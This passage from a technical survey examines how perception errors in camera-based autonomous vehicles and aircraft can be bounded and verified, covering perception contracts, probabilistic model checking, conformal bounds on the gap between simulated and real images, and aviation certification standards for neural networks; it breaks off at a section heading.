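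## Can a bound on perception errors replace a specification of images?

A developer can leave images out of the proof instead of bringing them in through a renderer or image generator. The developer states how large the perception module's errors may be in each situation and proves that the system is safe as long as the errors stay within that limit. Testing then has to show that the module's actual errors stay within it.

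### The two parts of a contract

A *perception contract* is a rule M that gives, for each true state s, the set M(s) of estimates that perception may return there. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

- *Conformance*: in every state and every environmental condition covered, the module's estimate lies in M(s).
- *Sufficiency*, which they call correctness: the closed loop stays safe even if perception returns the worst value in M(s) at every step.

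If the perception system conforms to the contract and the contract is sufficient for safety, the system is safe. The argument has the same structure as the one that joins perception to reasoning in CAMUS, but here the bound can vary with the state, and the evidence for conformance usually comes from tests. Either condition is easy to meet alone. Any perception system conforms to a contract that allows every estimate, and a contract that allows only the true value is sufficient for any sound controller.

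The car in the earlier example travels at 10 m/s towards a person and brakes when the estimated distance is 12 metres or less. It must brake whenever the true distance is 10.5 metres or less. A contract could allow an error of up to 10% of the true distance. At 10.5 metres the estimate is then at most 11.55 metres, so the car brakes in time. At 60 metres the contract allows an error of 6 metres, which does no harm.

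Suppose tests find errors of up to 10% in clear weather and 20% in fog. A contract that covers both must allow 20%. A person 10.5 metres away could then appear to be 12.6 metres away, so the proof fails. The developer can improve the module, change the braking rule or drop fog from the conditions covered.

### Learning a contract for a landing aircraft

Li and colleagues automated the last of these options for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. It starts about 2.3 kilometres from touchdown and must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun vary. The method works as follows:

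1. Sample states and lighting conditions, and record what the perception module estimates in each.
2. Fit a function for the typical estimate in each state, and another for a radius around it that contains a chosen share of the samples.
3. Enclose all the positions the aircraft could reach if every estimate may lie anywhere within that radius.
4. If this enclosure extends partly outside the boxes, divide the starting positions, remove the lighting conditions with the worst estimates, and repeat. If it lies completely outside at some moment, report a counterexample.

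A statistical inequality determines the number of samples. If a share q of n samples conforms, the true share is at least q − ε with probability 1 − δ, where

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, n is about 34,500, and Li and colleagues used 40,000 samples. Strictly, the formula requires a contract fixed before sampling, but this method fits the contract to the same samples it counts.

They also applied the method to a drone that flies through gates in a laboratory, with images from a neural radiance field of the room:

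| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, sun angle | Ambient light, fog |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Samples that conform to the final contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates that conform in simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in the remaining conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in the removed conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

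The map of safe lighting is useful in itself. On a scale where normal ambient light is 1.0, the method removed most conditions below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed some conditions with nearly normal light and the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, where glare hides the runway points. Perception works at the same sun angles when ambient light is 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun makes up for the dimness. A developer who varied light and sun one at a time would probably have missed both effects.

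The proof guarantees safety only for flights in which every estimate satisfies the contract. In the 30 simulated landings, about 410 of roughly 30,000 estimates violated it, an average of 14 per flight. Unless the violations were concentrated in a few flights, the guarantee did not apply to most of the landings. All 30 aircraft landed safely and only one left the computed enclosure, so the system evidently tolerates some violations. For flights with violations, however, the evidence of safety comes from the simulation, not the proof, and 30 safe landings are consistent with a failure rate of up to 10%.

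Relying on the proof would require a much higher conformance rate. If violations were independent, the violation rate would have to be below about 1 in 100,000 for a flight of 1,000 images to have a 99% chance of containing none. By the 3/n rule, establishing that rate takes 300,000 samples with no violations.

### From an estimate back to the truth

A running system has the estimate but not the true state, so an *inverse contract* maps each estimate to the set of true states that could have produced it. If the braking car's errors are at most 20%, an estimate of 14 metres means a true distance between 11.7 and 17.5 metres. The car can brake as if the shortest of these were the true distance. This makes the original braking rule safe in fog, but the car will sometimes brake for a person 18 metres away.

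Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested the idea on a real quadcopter. Conventional vision software located a printed marker on a landing pad. Its errors came mainly from a delay between the camera and the system tracking the quadcopter. A small network learned from 5,000 measurements to output an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Training penalised large ellipsoids as well as misses, because otherwise the network could avoid misses by outputting an ellipsoid the size of the room. If the ellipsoid did not fit in a target box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high, the quadcopter moved and measured again. It landed correctly in all 10 runs. When it followed the same procedure but treated the first estimate as exact, it failed in 9.

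The ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of test measurements at the delay used for training. When Sun and colleagues increased the camera's buffer from one image to five, the rate rose to 11.05%. The 0.19% figure is puzzling, because they describe about 300 measurements per setting, and a single miss would already be 0.33%. They also prove a general upper bound on the error rate, but it includes a term that grows with the ratio of network parameters to samples. With about 10,000 parameters and 5,000 samples, the bound is probably uninformative here.

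Miao and colleagues used inverse contracts to correct the perception of a simulated car that keeps its lane and its distance from the car in front. Their software picks the riskiest of all the states that could explain an estimate and gives the controller the values for that state. Risk is judged by closeness to the lane edge and the other car. They prove that the car stays safe if the true state is always among the candidates and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

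Their tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, for 54 scenarios. Given the true values, the car was safe in all 54. With the camera, it was safe in the 9 clear-weather scenarios and failed in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%) and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. On data kept out of training, the candidates included the true state 91.2% of the time. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to cases where the candidates did not include it.

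The failures depend strongly on the controller. All three controllers used the same perception and inverse contract, but the correction rescued all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third. Miao and colleagues collected the training data by driving with "a safe controller", so a controller that steers differently may take the car into positions that the data covers poorly.

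### Deriving the requirement from the safety property

Before any network exists, a developer can also work out what perception must get right. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an aircraft taxiing system related to the taxiing benchmark, but with a larger, 24-layer network. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and turn no more than 35 degrees from it.

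Their simplest model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (left, straight and right), so perception can return nine estimates. The controller turns left for three of them, turns right for three and goes straight for three. The method lets perception return any estimate at any step, finds the failures that can follow, and works backwards to the estimates that cause them. Ruling out those estimates leaves the *weakest assumption* about perception, and the system is safe exactly when perception satisfies it.

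For example, if the aircraft is on the right and heading right, it must turn left. It does so if perception reports the true state or either of two incorrect ones, "right, heading straight" and "centre, heading right". The other six estimates lead to a failure. This condition is less demanding than accuracy, and the industrial partner uses such conditions to help write requirements for the network.

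Păsăreanu and colleagues also derive an assumption about the estimates alone, so that a software monitor can check it in operation and stop the aircraft when an estimate violates it. The monitor has 7 states for the simplest model. For a model with 303 possible estimates, it has 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

The monitor works without the true position because, in the model, the aircraft starts on the centre line and every command moves it to exactly one new state. Its position can therefore be calculated from the commands alone. The monitor has seven states, the same number that the aircraft can reach in the model. On a real taxiway, wind and uneven ground would gradually make such a calculation wrong.

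### Perception as a table of probabilities

The weakest assumption identifies dangerous estimates but not how often a given network produces them. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) counted the taxiing network's estimates on 11,108 images and turned the counts into probabilities. Păsăreanu and colleagues give this version for the simplest model:

| True state | Estimated left | Estimated centre or straight | Estimated right |
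|---|---|---|---|
| Position left | 0.319 | 0.681 | 0 |
| Position centre | 0.002 | 0.962 | 0.036 |
| Position right | 0 | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Heading left | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Heading straight | 0.304 | 0.675 | 0.021 |
| Heading right | 0.107 | 0.377 | 0.516 |

With such a table, the system becomes a *Markov chain*, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then compute the chance that the system ever fails.

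The chance of failure within two decisions can be calculated by hand. Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight. The network often mistakes a straight heading for a left one, so the controller turns right with probability 0.294. The aircraft is then on the right and heading right, and it fails unless the controller turns left, which has probability 0.743. The chance of failing this way is therefore 0.294 × 0.257, or about 7.6%. Failures that begin with a left turn add another 0.1%.

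The 7.7% failure rate over two decisions is partly due to the coarse model, in which one turn moves the aircraft across a third of the taxiway. The monitor prevents failures by stopping the aircraft, but the chance of a stop approaches 1 over long runs. A more accurate network slows this increase.

The calculation also treats errors in successive images as independent, but glare that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) addresses part of this problem by building a separate model of perception for each environmental condition and bounding the chance of failure however the conditions alternate.

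### Intervals and new environments

Counts from a limited number of images give only approximate probabilities. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper et al., 2025) therefore replaces each probability with an interval. If 60 of 200 images from one state lead to a certain estimate, an ordinary 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.37. The model checker uses the values within these intervals that make failure most likely, which gives a lower limit on the chance of success. However, the paper's algorithm assigns intervals only to estimates that occurred in the data, and an estimate that never appeared in 200 images could still have a probability of 1.5%.

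They also test whether the model applies in a new environment. They use estimates collected there to work out which probability tables are plausible. For each state, the confidence that the model still holds is the share of plausible tables that fit inside the original intervals. The overall confidence is the median across states, which keeps states with little data from dominating the result. However, half the states may have lower confidence than the median, and the accompanying theorem requires the model to hold in all of them.

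The first evaluation involves no images. A simulated agent moves towards a target whose position it estimates with random noise. When the agent starts from the far corner, model checking gives a lower bound of 0.69 on its probability of success. The bound depends heavily on the size of the grid squares. In a separate test, it rose from 0.036 with squares 1 unit wide to 0.9998 with squares half that width. The 0.69 also came from half-unit squares, and the paper doesn't explain why it differs from the 0.9998.

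The overall confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 when nothing about the environment changed, and zero in all ten cases where Peper and colleagues added a constant error of 2.45 to 3 units to the estimates. The two situations were easy to tell apart, since even the smallest of these errors cut the success rate from 100% to about 50%. Developers most need help with smaller shifts, but Peper and colleagues excluded those because they could not classify them conclusively.

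In the second evaluation, a car in a valley has to swing back and forth to build up enough speed to reach the top, and a network estimates its position from a noisy camera image. For two starting states, the model checker guarantees success with a probability of 0.9991. In both, the car is already high on the final slope and moving fast towards the goal. According to the benchmark's standard equations, it reaches the goal within four steps even if the controller pushes backwards every time, so these guarantees are not evidence about the quality of the perception. Peper and colleagues name scale as the method's main limitation, and both of their systems have only two state variables.

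### Which samples?

Contracts can cover perception software that no verifier can analyse. The landing system combines a large network with a geometric calculation, and the drone's perception also depends on earlier images. The method doesn't require a simulator, because the samples can come from a real camera, as they did for the quadcopter.

The developer still has to decide which samples to take, which brings back much of the specification problem. A specification for a verifier has to define which images can occur. A conformance rate also depends on how often each situation occurs, so the developer needs to know even more about the environment. The landing contract held for 92.4% of samples from the whole region under study and 98.6% of samples from simulated flights, with the same contract and perception module. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems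 using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to fit error bounds that vary with the state, but those bounds also come from data.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee makes sense only if operating conditions follow the same distribution as the samples. They found the dangerous glare because they had chosen to vary the sun's angle. If they had left the sun in its normal position, straight along the runway, the same procedure could have produced a contract with a high conformance rate without revealing the problem.

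## Does a proof about simulated images hold for a real camera?

A proof about a simulator or learned generator applies to the images g(s), but a car acts on the images its camera records. The result also holds for the real camera if S includes every situation the car will meet (*coverage*) and g(s) is close to the camera's image in each of them (*realism*). The proof establishes neither condition, so a developer has to support both with other evidence.

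### What would make a proof carry over

Realism needs a number. Let d be a limit on how far any colour value in the real image may be from the same value in g(s), on a scale from 0 to 1. Three statements are then enough:

1. The real scene s belongs to S.
2. Every image the camera could record in scene s lies within d of g(s).
3. For every s in S and every pixel array x′ within d of g(s), ‖q(s) − p(x′)‖ ≤ e.

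Statements 1 and 2 imply that the real image x is one of the arrays that statement 3 covers, so p(x) is within e of the true value q(s). A verifier can check statement 3, which combines the CAMUS property with local robustness, but it can't check statements 1 and 2, because they are claims about streets and cameras.

Statement 3 is much harder to prove than the CAMUS property because it involves many more variables. A verifier that covers a range of distances and sun altitudes has two quantities to vary. Allowing for d adds 3,072 more, one for each colour value in a 32 × 32 image.

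The permitted d may also be small. In the earlier row of five pixels, the formula x₁ + 2x₂ gave the exact position of a white square. If each pixel value can be off by d, the estimate can be off by 3d, so keeping the error within 0.1 pixels requires a d of at most 0.033, or about 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

For some scenes, statement 3 is false whatever network is used. If two scenes are identical except that one contains a pedestrian, and their simulated images differ by at most 2d at any pixel, then the image halfway between them is within d of both. The network gives that image one answer, which is wrong for one of the two scenes. So a developer can't prove anything useful about pedestrians whose contrast with the background is below 2d, and those are the ones a camera is most likely to miss.

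Anything visible that S leaves out also makes d larger. If clothing is not a scene parameter, the same s describes a pedestrian in a white coat and one in a black coat. Real images of the two then differ by nearly 1 at some pixels, so d must be nearly 0.5. At 0.5, a plain grey image is within d of every image.

Statement 2 can be relaxed to require only that the real image lie within d of g(s′) for some nearby scene s′ in S. Without this change, even a slight turn of the camera would make the pixel bound "vacuously loose", as Estornell and colleagues put it. If q(s′) is within δ of q(s), the final error is at most e + δ.

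The other change is to measure realism in the network's output. If p's answers on the real and the simulated image differ by at most c, then

‖q(s) − p(x)‖ ≤ ‖q(s) − p(g(s))‖ + ‖p(g(s)) − p(x)‖ ≤ e + c.

The braking car in the earlier example could tolerate an error of 1.5 metres, so a proof with e = 1 metre leaves 0.5 metres for c. Pixel differences that don't affect the network's answer don't count towards c. But c applies to only one network, and the developer has to measure it again after any retraining.

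### How large is the gap?

Researchers commonly verify image networks for changes of up to 2/255 or 8/255 (about 0.031) in each colour value. The fidelity figures for learned generators use the same 0-to-1 scale, but they are root-mean-square errors over all pixels, while d limits the error at the worst pixel. The worst error in an image is never smaller than its root-mean-square error, so d must be at least as large as these figures. That makes d at least 0.032 for the best taxiing generator, slightly above 8/255, and at least 0.118 for the best braking generator, nearly four times 8/255. If d is 0.118, statement 3 fails for any obstacle that differs from its background by less than about 60 levels.

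The comparison is exact for methods that measure distance as the square root of the summed squared differences, because that distance equals the root-mean-square error times the square root of the number of values. A braking image has an error of 0.118 over 3,072 values, so the distance is 0.118 × √3,072, or about 6.5. Randomized smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.5 can certify a radius of at most 1.91. Certifying a radius of 6.5 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 1.7, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

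All of these errors are relative to simulated frames, and Akinwande and colleagues state that there is no formal guarantee relating their generator's images to those of the camera it replaces.

The best evidence comparing rendered images with photographs comes from Gaussian splats. In *QuantileGS*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rendered nine photographed scenes from new viewpoints and compared the results with held-out photographs. The average quality score they report corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.044, or 11 levels. This is a favourable case because the software had learned each scene from other photographs in the same collection, whereas a driving simulator has to render streets it has no photographs of.

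No theorem can establish d, because its proof would need a premise about what a camera records on a street, and that premise is itself a model of cameras and streets. Someone could prove that g stays within d of a more detailed simulator, but the same question would then arise about that simulator. The only way to find out how closely either simulator matches a real camera is to compare its images with photographs.

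### Estimating the gap from photographs

Comparing photographs gives errors for those photographs only. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns such a sample into a limit for the next one. Suppose a developer has n photographs, knows the true scene s for each, and computes the largest pixel difference between each photograph and g(s). For a permitted miss rate α, the developer calculates

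k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and sets d to the k-th smallest of the n errors. The next photograph's error is then at most d with probability at least 1 − α.

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 99 photographs and α = 10%, d is the 90th smallest error. With α = 1%, d is the largest of the 99 errors. For α = 0.1%, the developer needs at least 999 photographs to get any limit from the method.

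If a verifier then proves statement 3 for this d, the network is right on a new image from S with probability at least 1 − α. That may be too weak for driving, because a ten-second stop at 20 images a second involves 200 images. The chance of a miss somewhere in the stop could be as high as 200α, so keeping it to 1% requires an α of 1 in 20,000, and therefore at least 19,999 photographs. The developer can instead treat each recorded stop as one observation and use the error on its worst image. Then 99 stops are enough for the same 1% limit, but d has to be the largest error in any of them.

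The formula requires the old and new errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Errors drawn independently under one fixed set of conditions are exchangeable. If the old errors come from summer photographs and the new ones from a winter drive, they are not exchangeable, and the calculation would not reveal this. The validity check in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* can detect large changes of this kind, but only with data from the new environment.

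A more basic objection is that a developer who has photographs with known scenes could run p on them directly and count its mistakes, which gives a similar statistical guarantee without a proof. The proof is worth the effort mainly because d doesn't depend on the network, so once measured it can be reused for every later version of p. The same d may also hold for dangerous scenes, if there is reason to think the simulator draws them as accurately as the safe ones the developer photographed. Extending d this way is an engineering judgement, because the conformal guarantee covers only scenes like those in the sample.

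Xu and colleagues apply a refined version of the method to Gaussian splats. Unlike abstract rendering, their method limits the difference between a rendered image and a photograph. It works in three steps:

1. Compare renderings with photographs, and give every blob two extra numbers from which the renderer can predict, at each pixel, a typical error and a high error.
2. On photographs kept aside for calibration, calculate a score for each pixel: the actual error minus the predicted high error, divided by the gap between the two predictions.
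3. Take the k-th smallest score, multiply it by the gap at each new pixel, and add the result to the predicted high error there.

The correction is therefore larger where the prediction is less certain. The target was for 90% of pixels to stay within their limits:

| Photograph collection | Scenes | Within the limits before calibration | Within the limits after calibration | Average limit after calibration |
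|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLFF | 8 | 69.6% | 89.6% | 0.097 |
| Mip-NeRF 360 | 9 | 80.1% | 92.1% | 0.093 |
| LF | 4 | 96.3% | 96.4% | 0.069 |

Calibration helps, since the uncalibrated limits for LLFF failed on almost a third of pixels. But in six of the eight LLFF scenes, the calibrated limits still held for less than 90% of pixels, and in the worst scene they held for 84.6%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the calibration photographs separate does not make pixel errors exchangeable. Neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together, so millions of pixels from a few dozen photographs contain much less information than the same number of independent pixels would.

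These limits are also too wide for current verifiers. The average limit of 0.093 is about 24 levels. It bounds the mean error across the three colour channels, so the error in a single channel could be three times as large. Raising the target from 90% to 95% of pixels increases the average limit on Mip-NeRF 360 to 0.138.

Statement 2 also requires every pixel in an image to be within the limit at once, which a 90% rate per pixel does not ensure. If the pixels of an 8 × 16 image were independent, all 128 would be within their limits in about one image in 700,000. Errors cluster, so the true rate would be higher, but many images can still have pixels outside their limits when the average is high. Chu, Pan and Shi (2026) measured this on 13 real scenes in *View-Structured Conformal Prediction for 3D Gaussian Splatting*. They aimed for 90% of new views to have a set share of their pixels within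 the limits. Calibrating on all pixels together put 89.9% of pixels within the limits, but only 61.4% of views had the required share. Calibrating on whole views raised that 61.4% to about 92%.

Even those views can have some pixels outside the limits. A distant pedestrian may fill only 15 pixels, so a small share of pixels outside the limits could include the whole person.

### Do simulated results recur on real hardware?

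A more direct test is to run the same system in simulation and in reality. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of disagreement between the results. A *false alarm* is a failure in simulation that doesn't happen in reality, and it wastes engineers' time. *False confidence* arises when the simulator is easier on the system than the real world is, so testing misses real failures. The main risk for a proof about a simulator is false confidence, because the proof establishes that the system never fails in simulation.

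*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) provides rare figures for both. A neural network steered a small wheeled robot around a track using its camera. The researchers searched for sparse changes to the camera image that would make the robot leave the track, then tried 60 of them twice each in simulation and compared the outcomes with the physical robot:

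| | Robot left the track | Robot stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 58 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation | 28 | 31 |

Of the 61 failures in simulation, 95% recurred on the robot, so the simulator was a good way to find real faults. The safe results in simulation matter more for a proof, but only 31 of the 59 (53%) held on the robot. The simulator missed 28 of the 86 real failures, about a third.

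The 53% doesn't describe ordinary driving, because the researchers chose image changes likely to cause trouble, and the real robot failed in 72% of the comparisons. The simulated track was also a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns. The researchers suggest sensor noise, friction and lighting as possible reasons for the missed failures, but a robot that stays on the track when disturbed on a straight may well leave it on a bend. Some of the 28 could therefore have been missed because the simulated track lacked such tight turns, rather than because the simulation was unrealistic. The study also involved only one robot and one network.

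Researchers have worked much more on making simulators realistic than on showing that simulated results transfer to the real world. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in automated driving. Most (76%) try to reduce the gap, and 94% report some measurement or validation. But only 61 studies combine measures from more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Showing only that simulated images look more realistic doesn't establish that a test using them would give the right result.

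Using several simulators can reduce false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs the same scenario in three simulators and counts a failure as a real defect only if it occurs in all three. Agreement is weaker evidence when the simulators show the system behaving safely, because all three can lack the same object, and a proof on each of them would then not cover that object.

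### Situations nobody modelled

A proof covers every combination of parameter values within its ranges, including those nobody thought of. For example, Girard-Satabin and colleagues consider the white truck against a bright sky difficult for a human test designer to foresee. If a simulator has parameters for the truck's colour and the sky's brightness, the proof includes this combination.

A simulated image can't include an object that the simulator has no parameter for, such as a fallen tree or a person in a carnival costume. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, warned that simplified simulations may omit objects or effects that matter on the road. They judged a simulator by its purpose, since one that is good enough for testing route planning may be unsuitable for testing perception.

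*Fail2Drive* (2026) is a benchmark for this problem in simulation. It pairs each unfamiliar scenario with a familiar one that has the same location and traffic, so researchers can attribute a difference in driving to the one thing that changed. Its developers do not claim that the results transfer to real roads, and a benchmark can include only unfamiliar scenarios that someone thought to build.

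A developer can at least estimate how often the model is incomplete. If a share u of real situations lies outside S, and real images inside S exceed d with probability at most α, the chance of a wrong answer is at most u + α. If 3,000 randomly recorded scenes all fit within S, the 3/n rule gives a u below 1 in 1,000. Someone has to judge whether each scene fits the simulator's list of parameters, and the result applies only to the roads and seasons in the recordings.

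Another safeguard is a *run-time monitor*, a program that checks each image during operation and raises an alarm if the scene looks unfamiliar. If it misses a share m of the scenes outside S, the bound falls from u + α to m × u + α, provided the car can respond safely to an alarm. With u = 1% and m = 10%, the first term falls from 1% to 0.1%.

The monitor can raise false alarms on familiar images or miss unfamiliar scenes, and only the false alarm rate is easy to control. Conformal prediction can set the alarm threshold so that at most, say, 1 in 1,000 familiar images triggers it. At 20 images a second, that is still a false alarm every 50 seconds on average, and a car that stopped each time would be useless. Conformal prediction can't limit missed scenes in the same way, because that would need a representative sample of situations that nobody anticipated. Deliberately leaving deer out of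 S and then testing on them gives a miss rate only for deer.

The most obvious monitor can also miss violations of statement 2. It would search for the scene s′ whose simulated image is closest to the camera's, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds d. But statement 2 requires the camera's image to be close to g(s), where s is the true scene. If the simulator has no white trucks, a white truck against a bright sky may closely match a simulated empty road under a bright sky. The monitor would then raise no alarm, and the proof would guarantee that the network reports an empty road.

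### The dispute over world models

The same two conditions are central to a broader debate in AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes building AI systems with three components: a *world model* that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. A simulator-based proof has the same structure, with g and the equations of motion as the world model. The proposal is far more ambitious because it aims to cover AI systems with very general abilities.

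In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that formal verification works on fully specified systems of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete rules of this kind. Even with such rules, he argues, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to obtain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and says that one class of proposals there would require something like a thousand years of progress. He favours using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

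Supporters of formal methods reply that AI is rapidly getting better at proving theorems and at translating informal descriptions into formal ones, so work that was once impractical may soon be routine. They add that more capable attackers will make informal engineering riskier. Easier proofs would help with statement 3 but wouldn't establish statements 1 and 2, although AI systems could also help build better simulators and compare them with more photographs.

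A stronger reply is that a world model can be inexact as long as it is permissive enough to include what really happens, which is the role of d. For a braking car, the equation of motion with a safety margin is accurate enough, and engineers can check it on a test track. For camera images, the margin needed to include reality is currently larger than verifiers can handle, and for the biological effects of a new molecule, nobody knows how large it would have to be. Chip designers have long compromised by proving small parts of a design correct and testing the whole with randomised simulation.

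For camera-based systems, the attempts since 2024 that come closest to the proposal are still small. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, vary only the car's distance, its speed and the height of the sun in their braking proofs, and they list training on real camera data as a next step.

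## What do certification rules ask for, and where do proofs fit?

Aviation authorities already accept mathematical proofs about some aircraft software. The proofs are about programs that people write from detailed requirements, under a standard that both the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognise. Neural networks don't fit that standard, and much of the material meant to cover them is still guidance, proposals or drafts.

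### From requirements to code

The standard for conventional aircraft software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. The developer starts from what the system must do, breaks it down into requirements detailed enough to program from, and writes the code. For critical software, every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and every requirement must lead to code and tests. The amount of evidence required depends on the development assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety.

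The developer also measures structural coverage, the share of the code that the requirement-based tests run. If some code never runs during these tests, a requirement or a test is missing, or the code should not be there.

DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets a proof replace some of the tests. The methods must be sound, and the developer must justify every assumption. A proof doesn't run the code, so the developer needs a substitute for structural coverage. This includes showing that the requirements are complete, meaning they specify an output for all input conditions.

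Aircraft makers use such proofs routinely. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes how Airbus replaced unit tests of safety-critical code with "unit proof", starting with programs for the A400M, A380 and A350. A unit test runs one small part of a program on chosen inputs, whereas a unit proof covers every input. Dassault Aviation reports saving about a person-month per software release by using formal verification for robustness checks. In *FM@Collins*, a talk about formal methods at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2019) says these methods eliminate "some, but not all" testing.

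### What training does to the chain

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes how a trained network breaks this chain. Its behaviour comes from data instead of written requirements, and nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. Structural coverage also loses its value, because a single input exercises every neuron to some degree and can reach 100% coverage.

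A proof could make up for the lost traceability. Reluplex proved property φ₃ of the ACAS Xu networks without anyone knowing which weights produce the turn. But a proof still needs a requirement, and a complete set of requirements is hard to achieve. The ten ACAS Xu properties don't determine the right advice in every encounter. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that proofs have established selected properties of networks, but not full agreement with a reference policy across a complete grid of inputs. The original lookup table could serve as that reference for ACAS Xu, but a camera network has no equivalent table.

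The verifier would need approval too. Under DO-178C, a developer must qualify any tool that replaces a verification step unless someone checks its output separately. Proof certificates could therefore help with certification, since a small checker is much easier to qualify than a large verifier that runs on graphics processors.

### Aviation guidance in 2026

EASA's main guidance is its Concept Paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It centres on *learning assurance*, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in how a system learns from data. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, shows the steps as a W. This adds a second V, for data, training and checks on the trained model, to the usual V from requirements down to code and back up to testing.

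The developer must define an operational design domain for the machine-learning component itself. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), this domain also guides which data the developer selects, collects and prepares. For a camera, the distances and sun angles listed in the domain determine which photographs the developer needs.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, write that EASA's guidelines require the developer to demonstrate complete coverage of this domain, and that this is hard to do with existing methods when the domain has many parameters. Eight parameters with ten ranges each give 100 million combinations. That is far too many to photograph, and a proof can cover them all only if the images are simulated.

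The guidance also calls for robustness and for "quantifiable generalization bounds", limits on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs. Sources differ on how close this comes to requiring a proof. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* interprets the objectives as requiring verification against a formal specification. Bezzecchi and colleagues report only that formal methods are "being explored" as a way to comply. In an overview prepared for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks how the developer verified performance, generalisation and robustness, but doesn't mention proofs. It also acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data. On balance, a proof seems to be one possible form of evidence, but not a condition of approval.

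EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for several of the Concept Paper's objectives. The study is theoretical and recommends no specific method or tool.

None of this is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. The proposal was open for comment until 12 August.

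The standard closest in purpose to DO-178C is ED-324, also called ARP6983, which a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing. It covers data quality, training, verification and the step from the trained model to the aircraft's hardware. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, the first issue is limited to networks that stop learning before deployment and to Level C or below. The committee describes its approach as performance-based, with error thresholds that the system must meet, and the presentation doesn't mention formal proof. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page had given a target of 31 December 2026.

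The FAA has so far relied on individual projects instead of general rules. Its 2024 roadmap favours starting with less critical functions and approving only networks that stay fixed after training. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the FAA expects developers to set requirements for six characteristics of a trained model:

- *precision*, or how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the data;
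- *behaviour* inside and outside the operational design domain;
- *expected error* in use;
- *level of confidence* in the output;
- *sensitivity* to changes in the input;
- *data completeness*, meaning that the data cover all valid inputs.

Proofs are well suited to sensitivity and can also establish some behaviour inside the domain. Expected error is a statistical quantity that depends on how often each situation occurs. The FAA has criticised the draft joint standard for focusing on the development process instead of the deployed system. A proof concerns the network itself, so it should fit the FAA's approach fairly well.

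NASA (2024) also includes formal methods in its list of possible certification evidence for learned components, alongside coverage and traceability.

### Has an authority accepted a proof about a network?

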